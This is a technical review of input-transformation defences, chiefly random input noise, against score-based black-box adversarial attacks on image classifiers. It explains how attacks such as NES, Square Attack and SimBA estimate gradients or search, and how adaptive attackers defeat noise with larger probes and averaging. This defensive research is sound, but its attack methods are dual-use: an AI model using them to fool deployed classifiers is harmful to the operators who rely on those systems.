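# Input transformations as a defence against adaptive score-based attacks

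## How a score-based attack uses the model's answers

A score-based attack makes a machine-learning model err without access to its internals. The attacker submits many slightly altered copies of one input and uses the scores the model returns to choose the next alteration. Input transformation is one of the simpler defences. The model's operator changes every incoming picture before the model processes it, for example by adding a little noise, cropping it or compressing it. The scores are then for a different picture from the one the attacker sent, so they are a poorer guide to the next alteration. How much this protects the model depends a good deal on whether the attacker has noticed the transformation.

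### Scores, margins and two budgets

Most of the experiments concern image classifiers, which take a picture and return a score for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The scores are often probabilities, which add up to one. The model receives a picture as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels and so 3,072 numbers. Photographs from ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, have 268,203 numbers at the input size of Inception v3, a frequent target of attacks.

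An adversarial example is a picture that the model misclassifies even though it is close to one the model classifies correctly. Researchers mostly measure closeness by the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single colour value, or the ℓ2 distance, which is the ordinary straight-line distance and combines the changes over the whole picture. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest distance the attacker may go. For instance, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 lets the attacker change every colour value by up to a twentieth of its full range. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong class, which is harder.

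The other limit is the query budget, the number of pictures the attacker may send to the model while trying to fool it on one. Queries take time and usually cost money. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, estimated that an attack of a million queries on one commercial image filter would cost about $2,400. Researchers commonly stop at 1,000 or 10,000 queries per picture. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified pictures that the attacker gets the model to misclassify within both limits.

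What the attacker tries to bring down is the margin:

f(x) = (score of the correct class) − (highest score of any other class)

Suppose a model classifies a picture of a cat and assigns 0.65 to "cat", 0.25 to "dog" and the remaining 0.10 to everything else. The margin is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class, here 0.40. The prediction is correct while the margin is above zero and wrong once it falls below zero. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) minimises this margin. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) uses only the probability of the correct class, and *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) uses the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, which magnifies small changes. The argument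 about defences is the same for all three quantities.

### Other ways in

A white-box attacker has a copy of the model and can compute the gradient of the margin, which is how fast the margin changes with each pixel value. The attacker changes the picture in the direction opposite the gradient, brings the result back within the perturbation budget, and repeats. This method is called projected gradient descent. Most gradient-estimating score-based attacks follow the same procedure, but they have to estimate the gradient.

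In a transfer attack, the attacker first fools a substitute model and hopes that the same picture also fools the target. This needs no queries to the target, but its success depends on how much the two models resemble each other. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compare the two approaches in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, using an image generator to make natural-looking alterations rather than tiny pixel changes. With 720 queries per picture, their score-based version cut the average accuracy of eleven target models to 12.1%, compared with 17.7% for the strongest transfer attack they tried.

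A label-only attacker sees only the predicted class, so it has to search differently. According to *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), it usually starts from a picture the model already gets wrong and works back towards the original, while a score-based attacker starts from the original and works outwards. Attacking without the scores takes many more queries. Ilyas and colleagues (2018) ran targeted attacks on Inception v3 with changes of at most 0.05. The median attack took 11,550 queries with all the scores, 49,624 with only the top class and its score, and about 2.7 million with the label alone. These attacks were early and targeted, so the absolute numbers are dated, but the ordering has held up better. Against a ResNet-50 network, Chen and colleagues' score-based attack still did better than a label-only attack given ten times as many queries.

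That gap is why defenders care about scores. If a defence could make the scores worthless, a score-based attacker would be no better off than a label-only one.

### Gradient estimation

Score-based attacks come in two families. In the older one the attacker estimates the gradient and then proceeds as a white-box attacker would.

To get the slope in one direction, the attacker picks a list of random numbers u, as long as the picture itself, and adds a small multiple of it, μu. Two queries give f(x) and f(x + μu), and

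[f(x + μu) − f(x)] / μ

is roughly the rate at which the margin changes along u. Multiplying this number by u turns it back into a direction in picture space: it points along u if the margin rose and away from u if the margin fell. A single such probe says very little about a gradient with thousands of components, so the attacker takes m of them and averages:

g = (1/m) · Σ [f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)] / μ · uᵢ

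If the entries of each u are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the average approaches the gradient as the number of probes grows. The slope along u is the sum of each gradient component multiplied by the matching entry of u. When this slope is multiplied by u, products of two different entries average to zero and squares average to one, which leaves the gradient. When μ is above zero, the attacker recovers the gradient of a slightly blurred margin, which averages f over the neighbourhood the probes cover. The attacker then moves each number in the picture a small fixed amount against the sign of the corresponding entry of g, trims the result to the perturbation budget, and repeats the process from the new picture.

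The attacker could also probe one number at a time, but estimating a single gradient for Inception v3 would then take 268,204 queries. Probing in random directions lets the attacker stop much earlier. Ilyas and colleagues took this approach from natural evolution strategies (NES), a general optimisation method that gave their attack its name. They send probes in opposite pairs, x + μu and x − μu, and report needing a hundred to a thousand times fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimating attacks.

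*Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) reduces the number of queries further by using information the attacker already has. The gradient at one step closely resembles the gradient at the step before (a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction), and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. The paper's attack, Bandits, therefore carries the old estimate forward and corrects it, and it treats small tiles of the picture as units. Against Inception v3, with an ℓ∞ limit and a cap of 10,000 queries, NES failed on 22.2% of pictures and Bandits on 4.6%. Successful attacks took an average of 1,735 queries with NES and 1,117 with Bandits.

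One experiment in that paper took the true gradient of an ImageNet model, kept the correct sign for a random 20% of the pixel values, and set the other signs by coin toss. About half of the coin tosses were right, so about 60% of all the signs were correct, compared with 50% for pure guessing. A single large step, of size 0.05, along these signs fooled the undefended model on more than 60% of pictures, so even a very inaccurate gradient estimate can be enough for an attack. The result may not carry over to smaller perturbation budgets, but it suggests that making the attacker's estimate somewhat less accurate won't be an adequate defence.

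### Random search

In the other family, the attacker tries a change to the input without estimating a gradient, checks the new margin, and keeps the change only if the margin fell.

SimBA, the attack of Guo and colleagues, is one of the simplest score-based attacks. The attacker starts with a set of mutually perpendicular directions, each of which, in the basic version, changes a single colour value of a single pixel. The attacker draws one, adds a small step along it, and checks whether the probability of the correct class has fallen. If it has, the attacker keeps the step. If not, the attacker subtracts the step instead and checks again, and if neither helps, moves on to another direction. An update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average. The method works because useful directions are common. When Guo and colleagues sampled single-pixel directions for a ResNet-50, adding or subtracting the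 step lowered the probability for 73% of them, and for 98% when they used smooth, low-frequency patterns instead of single pixels.

Square Attack makes bigger changes at each step. The attacker first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel in each stripe by +ε or −ε, the limits of the perturbation budget. On each turn, the attacker then picks a square window at a random place, resets the shift of each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε, and queries the model once. The new square stays if the margin fell. The windows shrink as the attack goes on. Because the shifts are always +ε or −ε, every candidate uses nearly the whole budget. The square shape suits convolutional networks, whose filters process small square patches. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the same number of changed pixels across the picture instead, the average number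 of queries needed to attack a ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 339.

SignHunter has features of both gradient estimation and search. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, start from a random guess at the sign of every component of the gradient. They flip all the signs at once and keep the flip if it helps, then do the same with the first half of the picture, the second half, each quarter, and so on. They describe this as estimating the gradient's signs, while Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, class it as search. Both descriptions are fair, since the attack decides whether to keep each flip by comparing two of the model's answers.

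### One small subtraction

The cat picture from earlier has a margin of 0.40. With μ set to 0.01, the attacker tries two directions. The margin drops to 0.37 along u₁ and rises to 0.42 along u₂.

An attacker who estimates gradients computes (0.37 − 0.40)/0.01 = −3 for the first probe and (0.42 − 0.40)/0.01 = +2 for the second. Multiplying each direction by its result and averaging gives g = ½(−3u₁ + 2u₂) = −1.5u₁ + u₂. Moving against g means moving towards u₁ and, less strongly, away from u₂. An attacker who uses random search keeps the first change, which lowers the margin to 0.37. If the effects of the two changes add up, the second would raise the margin to 0.39, so the attacker rejects it. Under SimBA's rule, the attacker would then subtract u₂ and reach a margin of about 0.35.

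Gradient estimation and random search both rely on the difference f(x + μu) − f(x), and Qin and colleagues base their analysis of noise as a defence on this fact. Gradient estimation uses both the size and the sign of the difference, while random search needs only the sign. The difference is much smaller than either value of f, so a small change in either value can easily distort it.

Now let the operator put a transformation T in front of the model. The attacker no longer reads f(x) but f(T(x)), which is off by some error e(x) = f(T(x)) − f(x). The difference the attacker computes becomes

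[f(x + μu) − f(x)] + [e(x + μu) − e(x)]

The first bracket is the change the attacker wants to measure, and the second is the error the defence adds. If the transformation shifts both answers by the same amount, however large, the second bracket is zero and the attacker loses nothing. An error that varies from one query to the next does hurt the attacker. For example, suppose the defence changes the original picture's margin from 0.40 to 0.38 and the first probe's from 0.37 to 0.39. The attacker now sees a rise of 0.01 instead of a fall of 0.03. The estimated slope is +1 rather than −3, so this probe pulls the gradient estimate the wrong way, and an attacker using random search rejects a good move. The predicted class hasn't changed, and an ordinary user would hardly notice a difference of 0.02 in the margin.

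A random transformation produces this variation by making a new draw for every query. A fixed transformation such as compression can also produce it, because it might remove the probe entirely. T(x + μu) and T(x) are then the same image, and the attacker measures a difference of exactly zero.

Such errors affect the two families differently. Gradient estimation divides by μ, so with μ = 0.01 an error of 0.01 in the difference becomes an error of 1 in the slope. However, it also combines many probes, so independent errors partly cancel. Random search does neither, and a wrong reading directly causes at most one wrong decision. But the attacker compares each new reading with the lowest margin seen so far. If that margin was too low by chance, the attacker rejects real improvements until a reading comes out even lower.

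When the errors are random, the attacker can reduce them by sending each picture several times and averaging the scores. This averaging attack, which papers call expectation over transformation (EOT), requires extra queries.

### Why blocking the gradient is not enough

Some transformations, such as JPEG compression, involve rounding. A rounding function is flat except where it jumps, so its slope is either zero or undefined, and a white-box attacker can't get a usable gradient through it. Researchers call this gradient masking. Defences that appear strong because of it have a poor record against attacks that don't depend on the gradient.

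A score-based attacker treats the transformation and the model as one function that takes an image and returns scores. It checks only whether the margin fell, so it doesn't need to propagate gradients back through either part. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this approach on a handwritten-digit network that masks its gradients. Within an ℓ2 distance of 2.5, projected gradient descent with full access to the model and 100 restarts left 36.0% of the digits correctly classified, while Square Attack, using only scores, left 2.4%.

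Not every score-based attack did as well on that network. Bandits left 32.4% correct, SimBA 75.8% and SignHunter 94.9%. SignHunter failed because it tries only a restricted set of ℓ2 changes, but the Bandits figure fits a general concern about finite differences. If the surface is flat at the scale of the probe, the model's two answers are the same and the estimate is zero. The attacker can use a larger μ, but this makes the estimate cruder. Square Attack mostly avoids this problem because it makes large changes. With ε = 0.05, a colour value that goes from −ε to +ε moves by a tenth of its range, which a light rounding step will not erase.

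Krone and colleagues designed their attack, RIBA, for targets that can't be differentiated. The attacker gets only scores from the target. They record each perturbation they try and its score, train a tiny network on those records to predict the scores of new perturbations, and then take gradients through that network.

Rounding or compression may still help as a defence by removing the attacker's changes or making the scores change abruptly. Any protection has to come from these effects, not from the missing gradient.

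### How well the attacks do with no defence

Score-based attacks nearly always succeed against undefended models, so a defence should be judged against that baseline. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) ran several such attacks against a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, allowing an ℓ∞ change of 0.05 and 1,000 queries per picture. Square Attack succeeded on 99.38% of the pictures, using about 112 queries on average. The table compares this with other undefended results, all for ℓ∞ changes.

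| Attack | Target model and data | ε | Query budget | Success rate | Average queries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 99.38% | 112 | Javeri and colleagues |
| SignHunter | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 98.97% | 230 | Javeri and colleagues |
| Bandits | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 98.03% | 186 | Javeri and colleagues |
| Square Attack | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 10,000 | 100% | 147 | Krone and colleagues |
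| SimBA | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 10,000 | 99.81% | 233 | Krone and colleagues |
| RIBA | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 10,000 | 100% | 107 | Krone and colleagues |
| Square Attack | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.05 | 1,000 | 99.47% | 134 | Javeri and colleagues |
| Square Attack | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.05 | 10,000 | 100% | 73 | Andriushchenko and colleagues |

The averages count only successful attacks. They can mislead once a defence is in place, because an attack that succeeds only on the easiest pictures will have a low average despite its low success rate. The type of limit on the perturbation also matters. When Javeri and colleagues limited the ℓ2 distance to 1.0 instead, Square Attack succeeded 87.76% of the time on the same CIFAR-10 network and took 466 queries on average. In the original Square Attack experiments on VGG-16, an ImageNet network, the median was a single query, so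 the opening stripes were enough for at least half of the pictures the attack fooled.

The attacker has to detect small changes in the scores. If a margin starts at 0.9 and 112 queries bring it to zero, it falls by an average of 0.008 per query, including failed proposals. Accepted proposals reduce it by more than that, but the reductions are still small compared with the margin, so even a slight disturbance to the scores can be as large as the changes the attacker needs to detect.

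### What a transformation is, and what the attacker knows about it

An input transformation is a change the operator makes to every input before the model processes it. It may be fixed, like resizing every picture to the same dimensions, or random, with a new draw for each query. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) distinguishes input transformations from defences that alter only the scores, and points out that transforming a picture may change its predicted class, so some ordinary users get wrong answers. An operator who edits only the scores can keep the top class unchanged. Transformations therefore have to be mild, because noise heavy enough to ruin every score comparison would also ruin the classifier.

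Fu and colleagues also complain that designers of defences tend to assume an attacker who never adjusts. An adaptive attacker knows or works out the defence and changes the attack to suit it. How much such an attacker can do depends on exactly what they know, which varies across published tests.

An attacker who doesn't know about the transformation runs a standard attack. The model still computes every score from the transformed picture, so the search already favours changes that work after the transformation. If the transformation is fixed, any change that pushes the margin below zero is an adversarial example for the whole system.

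An attacker who knows the type of transformation can choose a countermeasure without knowing the transformation's settings. For example, if the attacker knows that the operator adds random noise, they can average the scores from repeated queries or use larger probes that stand out from the noise. Two queries can be enough to detect randomness. If the same picture gets different scores, something in the system is random, but this doesn't show whether the randomness enters before or after the model.

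An attacker who knows the exact settings of the transformation (the crop size, noise strength or compression quality) can run it on their own computer, without using any queries, and see which changes survive it. A transformation-aware attack searches only among those changes. If the transformation is fixed, the attacker also knows exactly which image the model will receive. If it is random, they know only the probabilities of the possible outcomes and can't predict which one will be drawn for each query.

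## Random noise added to every query

The simplest random transformation is to add a little noise, which Qin and colleagues call Random Noise Defense. When someone submits a picture x, the model returns its scores for x + νv. The vector v contains one random number, with mean 0 and variance 1, for each value in the picture, and ν sets the strength of the noise. The operator draws a new v for every query, so an attacker who wants to compare x with x + μu gets scores for two pictures with different noise.

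Byun, Go and Kim (2021) proposed the same method, under the name Small Noise Defense, in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*. It takes one line of code and no retraining. The noise strength is usually 0.01 or 0.02. The ImageNet accuracy of their ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 75.5% with noise of 0.01 and to 73.9% with 0.02. A small ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 lost more, falling from 91.3% to 90.6% with noise of 0.01 and to 87.6% with 0.02.

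### Why noise hurts the attacker more than the user

Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, noise of strength 0.01 has an ℓ2 length of about 0.01 × √3,072 = 0.55, which is more than half the ℓ2 budget of 1.0 that attackers often get. It still rarely changes the prediction, because it points in a random direction. If the margin's gradient has length G, an attacker who knew the gradient and moved 0.55 straight against it would lower the margin by about 0.55G. Random noise of the same length shifts the margin up or down by only about 0.01G.

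The attacker's probes also point in random directions, so they are just as inefficient. A probe μu typically changes the margin by μG. With the defence in place, the gradient estimate from one probe becomes

[f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂)] / μ · u

The two noise draws together add an error of about √2·νG to the difference in the brackets. This error is about √2·ν/μ times the change the attacker wants to measure, regardless of G. With ν = 0.02 and μ = 0.001, the error is about 28 times as large as the change.

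Byun and colleagues measured the noise in the margin by sending each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures through the model 100 times with noise of 0.01. The margin's standard deviation averaged 0.04, five times the average gain of 0.008 per query in the earlier Square Attack example. In their ImageNet tests, with 20,000 queries and an ℓ2 limit of 5, the noise cut SimBA's success rate from 74.4% to 10.0% and Bandits' from 98.4% to 16.4%.

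### Two theorems and a criticism

Qin and colleagues support the defence with two main theorems. Both assume that the margin changes by at most L per unit of ℓ2 distance.

The convergence theorem concerns attackers who estimate gradients. Because every answer contains noise, such an attacker is really working on the noise-smoothed margin f_ν(x), which is the average of f(x + νv) over all possible draws of v. As the attack nears a point where small changes no longer help, the gradient of this function shrinks towards zero. The theorem states that after Q steps the squared length of the gradient, averaged over the steps, is at most about

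C · (ν/μ + 0.71) / √Q

where C depends on L, the perturbation budget and the size of the picture. To push this bound down to a fixed level, the attacker needs a number of steps proportional to (ν/μ + 0.71)². Compared with no noise, that is about 6 times as many when ν equals μ, and about 860 times as many when ν is 20 times μ.

The sign theorem concerns random search. Let h be the true difference f(x + μu) − f(x), and d the number of colour values in the picture. The probability that noise gives the measured difference the wrong sign is at most

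2Lν√d / |h|

The sign can flip only if the error is at least |h|, and by Markov's inequality the chance of that is at most the average error divided by |h|. The average error is at most 2Lν√d, since each noise vector has length about ν√d.

Fu and colleagues rightly object that these are upper bounds on how often the attacker errs, whereas a defender needs lower bounds on the attacker's errors or on the number of queries the attack takes. A guarantee that the attacker errs at most 40% of the time also holds for an attacker who never errs. The convergence theorem has the same problem. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Supplementary Materials of Random Noise Defense against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, call the resulting number of queries a lower bound, but their proof shows only that this many are enough, and the attacker may need far fewer. The theorem also counts queries until the gradient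 is small, and many attacks fool the model long before then.

The sign bound is also too loose to be informative at realistic values. If an attacker can reduce a CIFAR-10 image's margin from 0.9 to zero within an ℓ2 distance of 1, then L must be at least 0.9. With ν = 0.02 and a true difference of 0.02, the bound on the error probability is about 100, far above the trivial bound of 1.

Fu and colleagues also find the assumptions too restrictive, since Qin and colleagues require bounded rates of change for both the margin and its gradient. This criticism applies fully only to a further theorem on averaging, because the two theorems above need only the bound on the margin.

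The ratio ν/μ still matters, and a rougher calculation gives a more useful number. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, treat the margin as a straight slope near the current picture and relate the attacker's chance of a wrong decision to an arctangent. For noise added to the input, the same reasoning gives

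probability of a wrong sign = arctan(√2·ν/μ) / π

By this formula, the attacker goes wrong 30% of the time when ν equals μ and 49% of the time when ν is 20 times μ. The error rate can never exceed 50%, which is equivalent to random guessing. The formula is an estimate and fails where the margin curves sharply.

### Larger probes

An attacker who suspects noise can increase μ without making extra queries, and a probe ten times as large reduces the effect of the noise by a factor of ten. The failure rates below come from Qin and colleagues, who ran NES with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and 10,000 queries against VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and Inception v3 on ImageNet.

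| Probe size μ | CIFAR-10, no noise | CIFAR-10, ν = 0.01 | CIFAR-10, ν = 0.02 | ImageNet, no noise | ImageNet, ν = 0.01 | ImageNet, ν = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0% | 62.1% | 68.8% | 13.9% | 87.0% | 89.3% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 43.7% | 48.4% | 11.7% | 71.1% | 76.2% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 6% | 5% | 17.9% | 31.3% |

On CIFAR-10, noise that stopped more than 60% of attacks with the smallest probes stopped almost none with the largest. Qin and colleagues say that earlier work, including that of Byun and colleagues, overestimated how well small noise defends because it didn't consider that attackers could use larger probes. Larger probes helped the Bandits attack less. With ν = 0.01, its failure rate on CIFAR-10 fell only from 74.4% to 58% over the same range of probe sizes.

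The attacker can't keep enlarging the probe, because a large probe measures the average slope over a wide region, which may differ from the slope at the picture itself. On Inception v3 without any defence, enlarging the probe from μ = 0.01 to 0.05 raised the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8% and that of Bandits from 5.0% to 25.7%. An intermediate size therefore works best. When Nguyen and colleagues attacked a noise-defended VGG19 on CIFAR-10 with NES, the model's accuracy was 93.4%, 89.5%, 88.0% and 93.6% for probes of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2.

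In random search, the size of each proposed change acts as the probe size, which largely explains which attacks still work under noise. SimBA changes one colour value at a time, by 0.2 in these tests. If the gradient is spread evenly over the picture, each change shifts the margin by about 0.2G/√d, or 0.0036G on CIFAR-10 and 0.0004G on Inception v3. Noise of 0.02 adds an error of 0.028G to each comparison, which is 8 times that shift on CIFAR-10 and about 70 times on ImageNet. As expected, SimBA failed on 65.0% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 89.1% of ImageNet pictures with noise, compared with 0% and 19.5% without it.

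Noise hinders Square Attack much less. Suppose the attack flips every value in a window covering 5% of the picture from −0.05 to +0.05 or back. This typically changes the margin by about 0.022G, whatever the size of the picture, so signal and noise are about equal. Larger windows help the attack further. With ν = 0.02 on Inception v3, enlarging the window from 10% to 50% of the picture lowered the failure rate from 26.4% to 15.4%, but without noise the same change raised it from 0.3% to 8%. Larger windows also take more queries. On an undefended WideResNet-16, going from 30% to 50% roughly doubled the average number of queries, from 122 to 250.

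### Averaging the noise away

The other reply is the averaging attack. Suppose a change truly lowers the margin by 0.02, and each answer has noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, a little more than Byun and colleagues measured. The difference between two single answers has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2 = 0.071, so the attacker sees a fall only about 61% of the time. Averaging M answers at each point divides the noise by √M:

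| Queries per point | Noise in the difference | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.071 | 61% |
| 10 | 0.022 | 81% |
| 25 | 0.014 | 92% |

To be right 99% of the time, the attacker would need 68 queries per point. Halving the true difference quadruples the number of repeats needed for the same reliability, so averaging takes the most queries when the attack is progressing in small steps. An attacker using random search can avoid about half of these queries by keeping the average for the current picture and querying only each new candidate.

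A sensible attacker would enlarge the probe before averaging repeated queries, because this reduces the relative noise with far fewer queries, as long as the larger probe still works. Making the probe ten times as large reduces the relative noise as much as 100 repeats would. NES failed on 76.2% of ImageNet pictures with μ = 0.001 and ν = 0.02. Raising μ to 0.01 cut this to 31.3% with no extra queries, whereas ten repeats at the old probe size used ten times the query budget and cut it only to 69.1%.

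### Is the smoothed margin good enough?

As an attacker repeats a query, the average result approaches the noise-smoothed margin f_ν(x) rather than the true margin f(x). Byun and colleagues consider this a further obstacle for the attacker and give the example of F(x) = xᵀx, the sum of the squared values of x. At x = 0 the true value is 0, but the average under noise with standard deviation σ is dσ², where d is the number of values in x. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values and σ = 0.01, that is about 15.

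The example favours the attacker. The average is too high by dσ² at every point, so the error cancels when the attacker subtracts one average from another. The other example is a single ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its error varies from point to point, but the smoothed function still slopes in the same direction as the original, and it also slopes where the original is flat. A deep network could behave worse than either example, and smoothing might reverse the sign of some differences, which happens in neither.

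Qin and colleagues make a related argument that averaging helps the attacker only up to a limit. The bound on the attack's progress in their theorem contains one noise term that shrinks as M grows and another, proportional to ν⁴d³/μ², that remains even with unlimited repeats. But the remaining term comes from the way the proof handles the gap between f_ν and f. The proof bounds this gap separately at two neighbouring points, even though the points share most of it. With unlimited repeats, the attacker has exact values of f_ν and can run an ordinary attack on it. Since f_ν changes no faster than f, the noise-free bound applies, and it doesn't contain the extra term.

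The smoothed margin is also close to what the attacker needs. The operator runs the noisy system, so an image that fools it on average is a useful adversarial example even if the noise-free model would classify it correctly. Nguyen and colleagues define success this way, by the class with the highest average score. Smoothing therefore gives little protection against an attacker with enough queries, and mainly increases the number of queries an attack needs.

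### How much averaging helped in tests

Qin and colleagues tested averaging with ν = 0.02 and a fixed total of 10,000 queries, so an attacker who repeated each query ten times could test only a tenth as many pictures. The gradient-estimating attacks used μ = 0.001. The figures are failure rates for one, five and ten queries per point. SimBA had an ℓ2 limit and the others an ℓ∞ limit. ECO, another random-search attack, changes the picture in blocks.

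| Attack | CIFAR-10: 1 | 5 | 10 | ImageNet: 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 30.1% | 16.2% | 12.1% | 35.3% | 20.0% | 17.1% |
| SignHunter | 36.7% | 22.4% | 19.1% | 53.2% | 45.6% | 43.1% |
| Bandits | 69.6% | 58.2% | 54.3% | 60.4% | 52.3% | 49.0% |
| SimBA | 65.0% | 46.7% | 39.6% | 89.1% | 87.8% | 86.9% |
| NES | 48.4% | 45.2% | 44.3% | 76.2% | 77.5% | 78.1% |
| ECO | 72.0% | 76.1% | 79.3% | 66.6% | 67.8% | 69.2% |

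Averaging cut Square Attack's failure rate by more than half on both datasets. It helped SimBA on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on ImageNet, as expected from the estimate above. Averaging ten repeats reduces the noise from about 8 to 2.5 times SimBA's signal on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the noise falls from about 70 to 23 times the signal, which leaves SimBA's decisions nearly random.

NES got slightly worse on ImageNet. Qin and colleagues suggest that it ran out of steps, and their settings make this plausible. Each step used 60 probes and moved every colour value by 0.005. With ten repeats, a step takes at least 600 queries, which leaves at most 16 steps, and reaching the edge of the perturbation budget takes ten steps in the same direction. On CIFAR-10 the attack had up to 33 steps and could reach the edge in five. Repeating queries is a poor idea for NES in any case, because a probe in a new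 direction uses as many queries as a repeat, averages out the noise equally well, and also gives the attacker information about that direction.

The exact failure rates in this test are somewhat uncertain, because the supplement gives 21.5% and 26.4% for Square Attack without averaging, instead of 30.1% and 35.3%, at what appear to be the same settings. Averaging doesn't always help the attack either. Under an ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10, ten repeats raised Square Attack's failure rate from 70.8% to 81.5% but lowered NES's from 65.6% to 52.3%. Qin and colleagues don't explain the difference.

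Nguyen and colleagues found that averaging had a much larger effect. They defended a VGG19 on CIFAR-10 with input noise that lowered its clean accuracy from 96.3% to 94.9%. After 10,000 queries per picture, Square Attack left 27.1% of pictures correctly classified without averaging and 3.2% with averaging over ten repeats. SignHunter left 21.8% without averaging and 7.6% with it. NES again did worse with averaging, leaving 78.8% correctly classified instead of 58.0%.

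Byun and colleagues, by contrast, saw almost no gain from averaging repeated queries. Against noise of 0.01 on ImageNet, the low-frequency version of SimBA succeeded on 10.4% of images with 20,000 queries, and on 11.2% with ten repeats and 200,000 queries. Bandits did worse with averaging. Both attacks used essentially their default settings, and averaging may help very little if the attacker keeps taking tiny steps.

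An attacker who sees only labels can also average, by repeating each query and taking the most frequent class. Byun and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with HopSkipJump, a label-only attack. With 10,000 queries in total, five repeats reduced the attack's success rate from 22.7% to 18.2%, and they concluded that the query budget limits averaging. In their own results for 200,000 queries, however, twenty repeats raised the success rate from 31.0% to 46.6%.

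Noise can leave a score-based attack with about the same success rate as a label-only one. In tests by Qin and colleagues on ImageNet, RayS, another label-only attack, failed on 6.7% of pictures without noise and 32.6% with ν = 0.02. NES, which uses all the scores, failed on 31.3% even with the best of the three probe sizes in the table. Square Attack still failed less often than both.

### Training the model to tolerate noise

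Stronger noise would protect better if the model could still classify images accurately. Qin and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model on noisy training images, which lets them raise ν from 0.02 to 0.05. They also add noise of 0.05 to models trained on adversarial examples (adversarial training). In these tests the attacker could use whichever probe size and number of repeats (one, five or ten) worked best, so the results are a better guide than those of any test with fixed settings. The last three columns are failure rates under an ℓ∞ limit.

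| Data and model | Defence | Clean accuracy | NES | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | None | 96.6% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| | Noise, ν = 0.02 | 93.6% | 5% | 22.6% | 11.6% |
| | Fine-tuning and noise, ν = 0.05 | 92.4% | 51.6% | 40.7% | 37.8% |
| | Adversarial training | 89.5% | 80.7% | 47.6% | 49.9% |
| | Adversarial training and noise, ν = 0.05 | 87.4% | 84.2% | 73.7% | 73.0% |
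| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | None | 74.9% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| | Noise, ν = 0.02 | 73.0% | 24.5% | 31.4% | 10.1% |
| | Fine-tuning and noise, ν = 0.05 | 71.2% | 42.1% | 34.8% | 14.6% |
| | Adversarial training | 61.6% | 72.4% | 28.9% | 15.9% |
| | Adversarial training and noise, ν = 0.05 | 58.2% | 86.4% | 63.2% | 38.6% |

Noise alone is a weak defence. Against a tuned Square Attack, it protected 11.6% of images on CIFAR-10 and 10.1% on ImageNet. Fine-tuning helped considerably on CIFAR-10, but it raised the ImageNet figure only to 14.6% and lowered accuracy by almost two points. The ImageNet gain may have been modest partly because a model that has learned to ignore noise also gives the attacker steadier scores.

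Adversarial training combines better with noise. It makes the margin harder to lower, so the attacker has to detect smaller differences through the noise. Square Attack's failure rate on ImageNet was more than twice as high with both defences as with either alone. But the combined model classifies only 58.2% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 74.9% for the undefended model.

The combination also helps when the attacker has a substitute model. Subspace Attack, a hybrid method, uses gradients from substitute models to choose query directions, so it relies less on the target's scores. Byun and colleagues found that noise of 0.01 reduced its success rate on ImageNet from 100% to 61.2% with 20,000 queries. With adversarial training alone the rate was 81.6%, and with both defences it was 42.4%. Excluding images that the model misclassified before any attack lowers the last two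 figures to 55.6% and 16.4%.

### Noise inside the network

Nguyen and colleagues add the noise to the output of one or more layers inside the network instead of to the picture. This is no longer an input transformation in the strict sense, but it disturbs the scores in much the same way. The error relative to the attacker's signal becomes

√2 · (ν/μ) · (G_layer / G_input)

where G_layer is the length of the margin's gradient with respect to the layer's output, and G_input is its length with respect to the picture. The operator can therefore gain by choosing a layer whose output strongly affects the margin. The ratio of the gradients also tends to rise as the picture moves towards an adversarial example. Nguyen and colleagues measured this after a single gradient step, and it suggests that the defence gets stronger during the attack.

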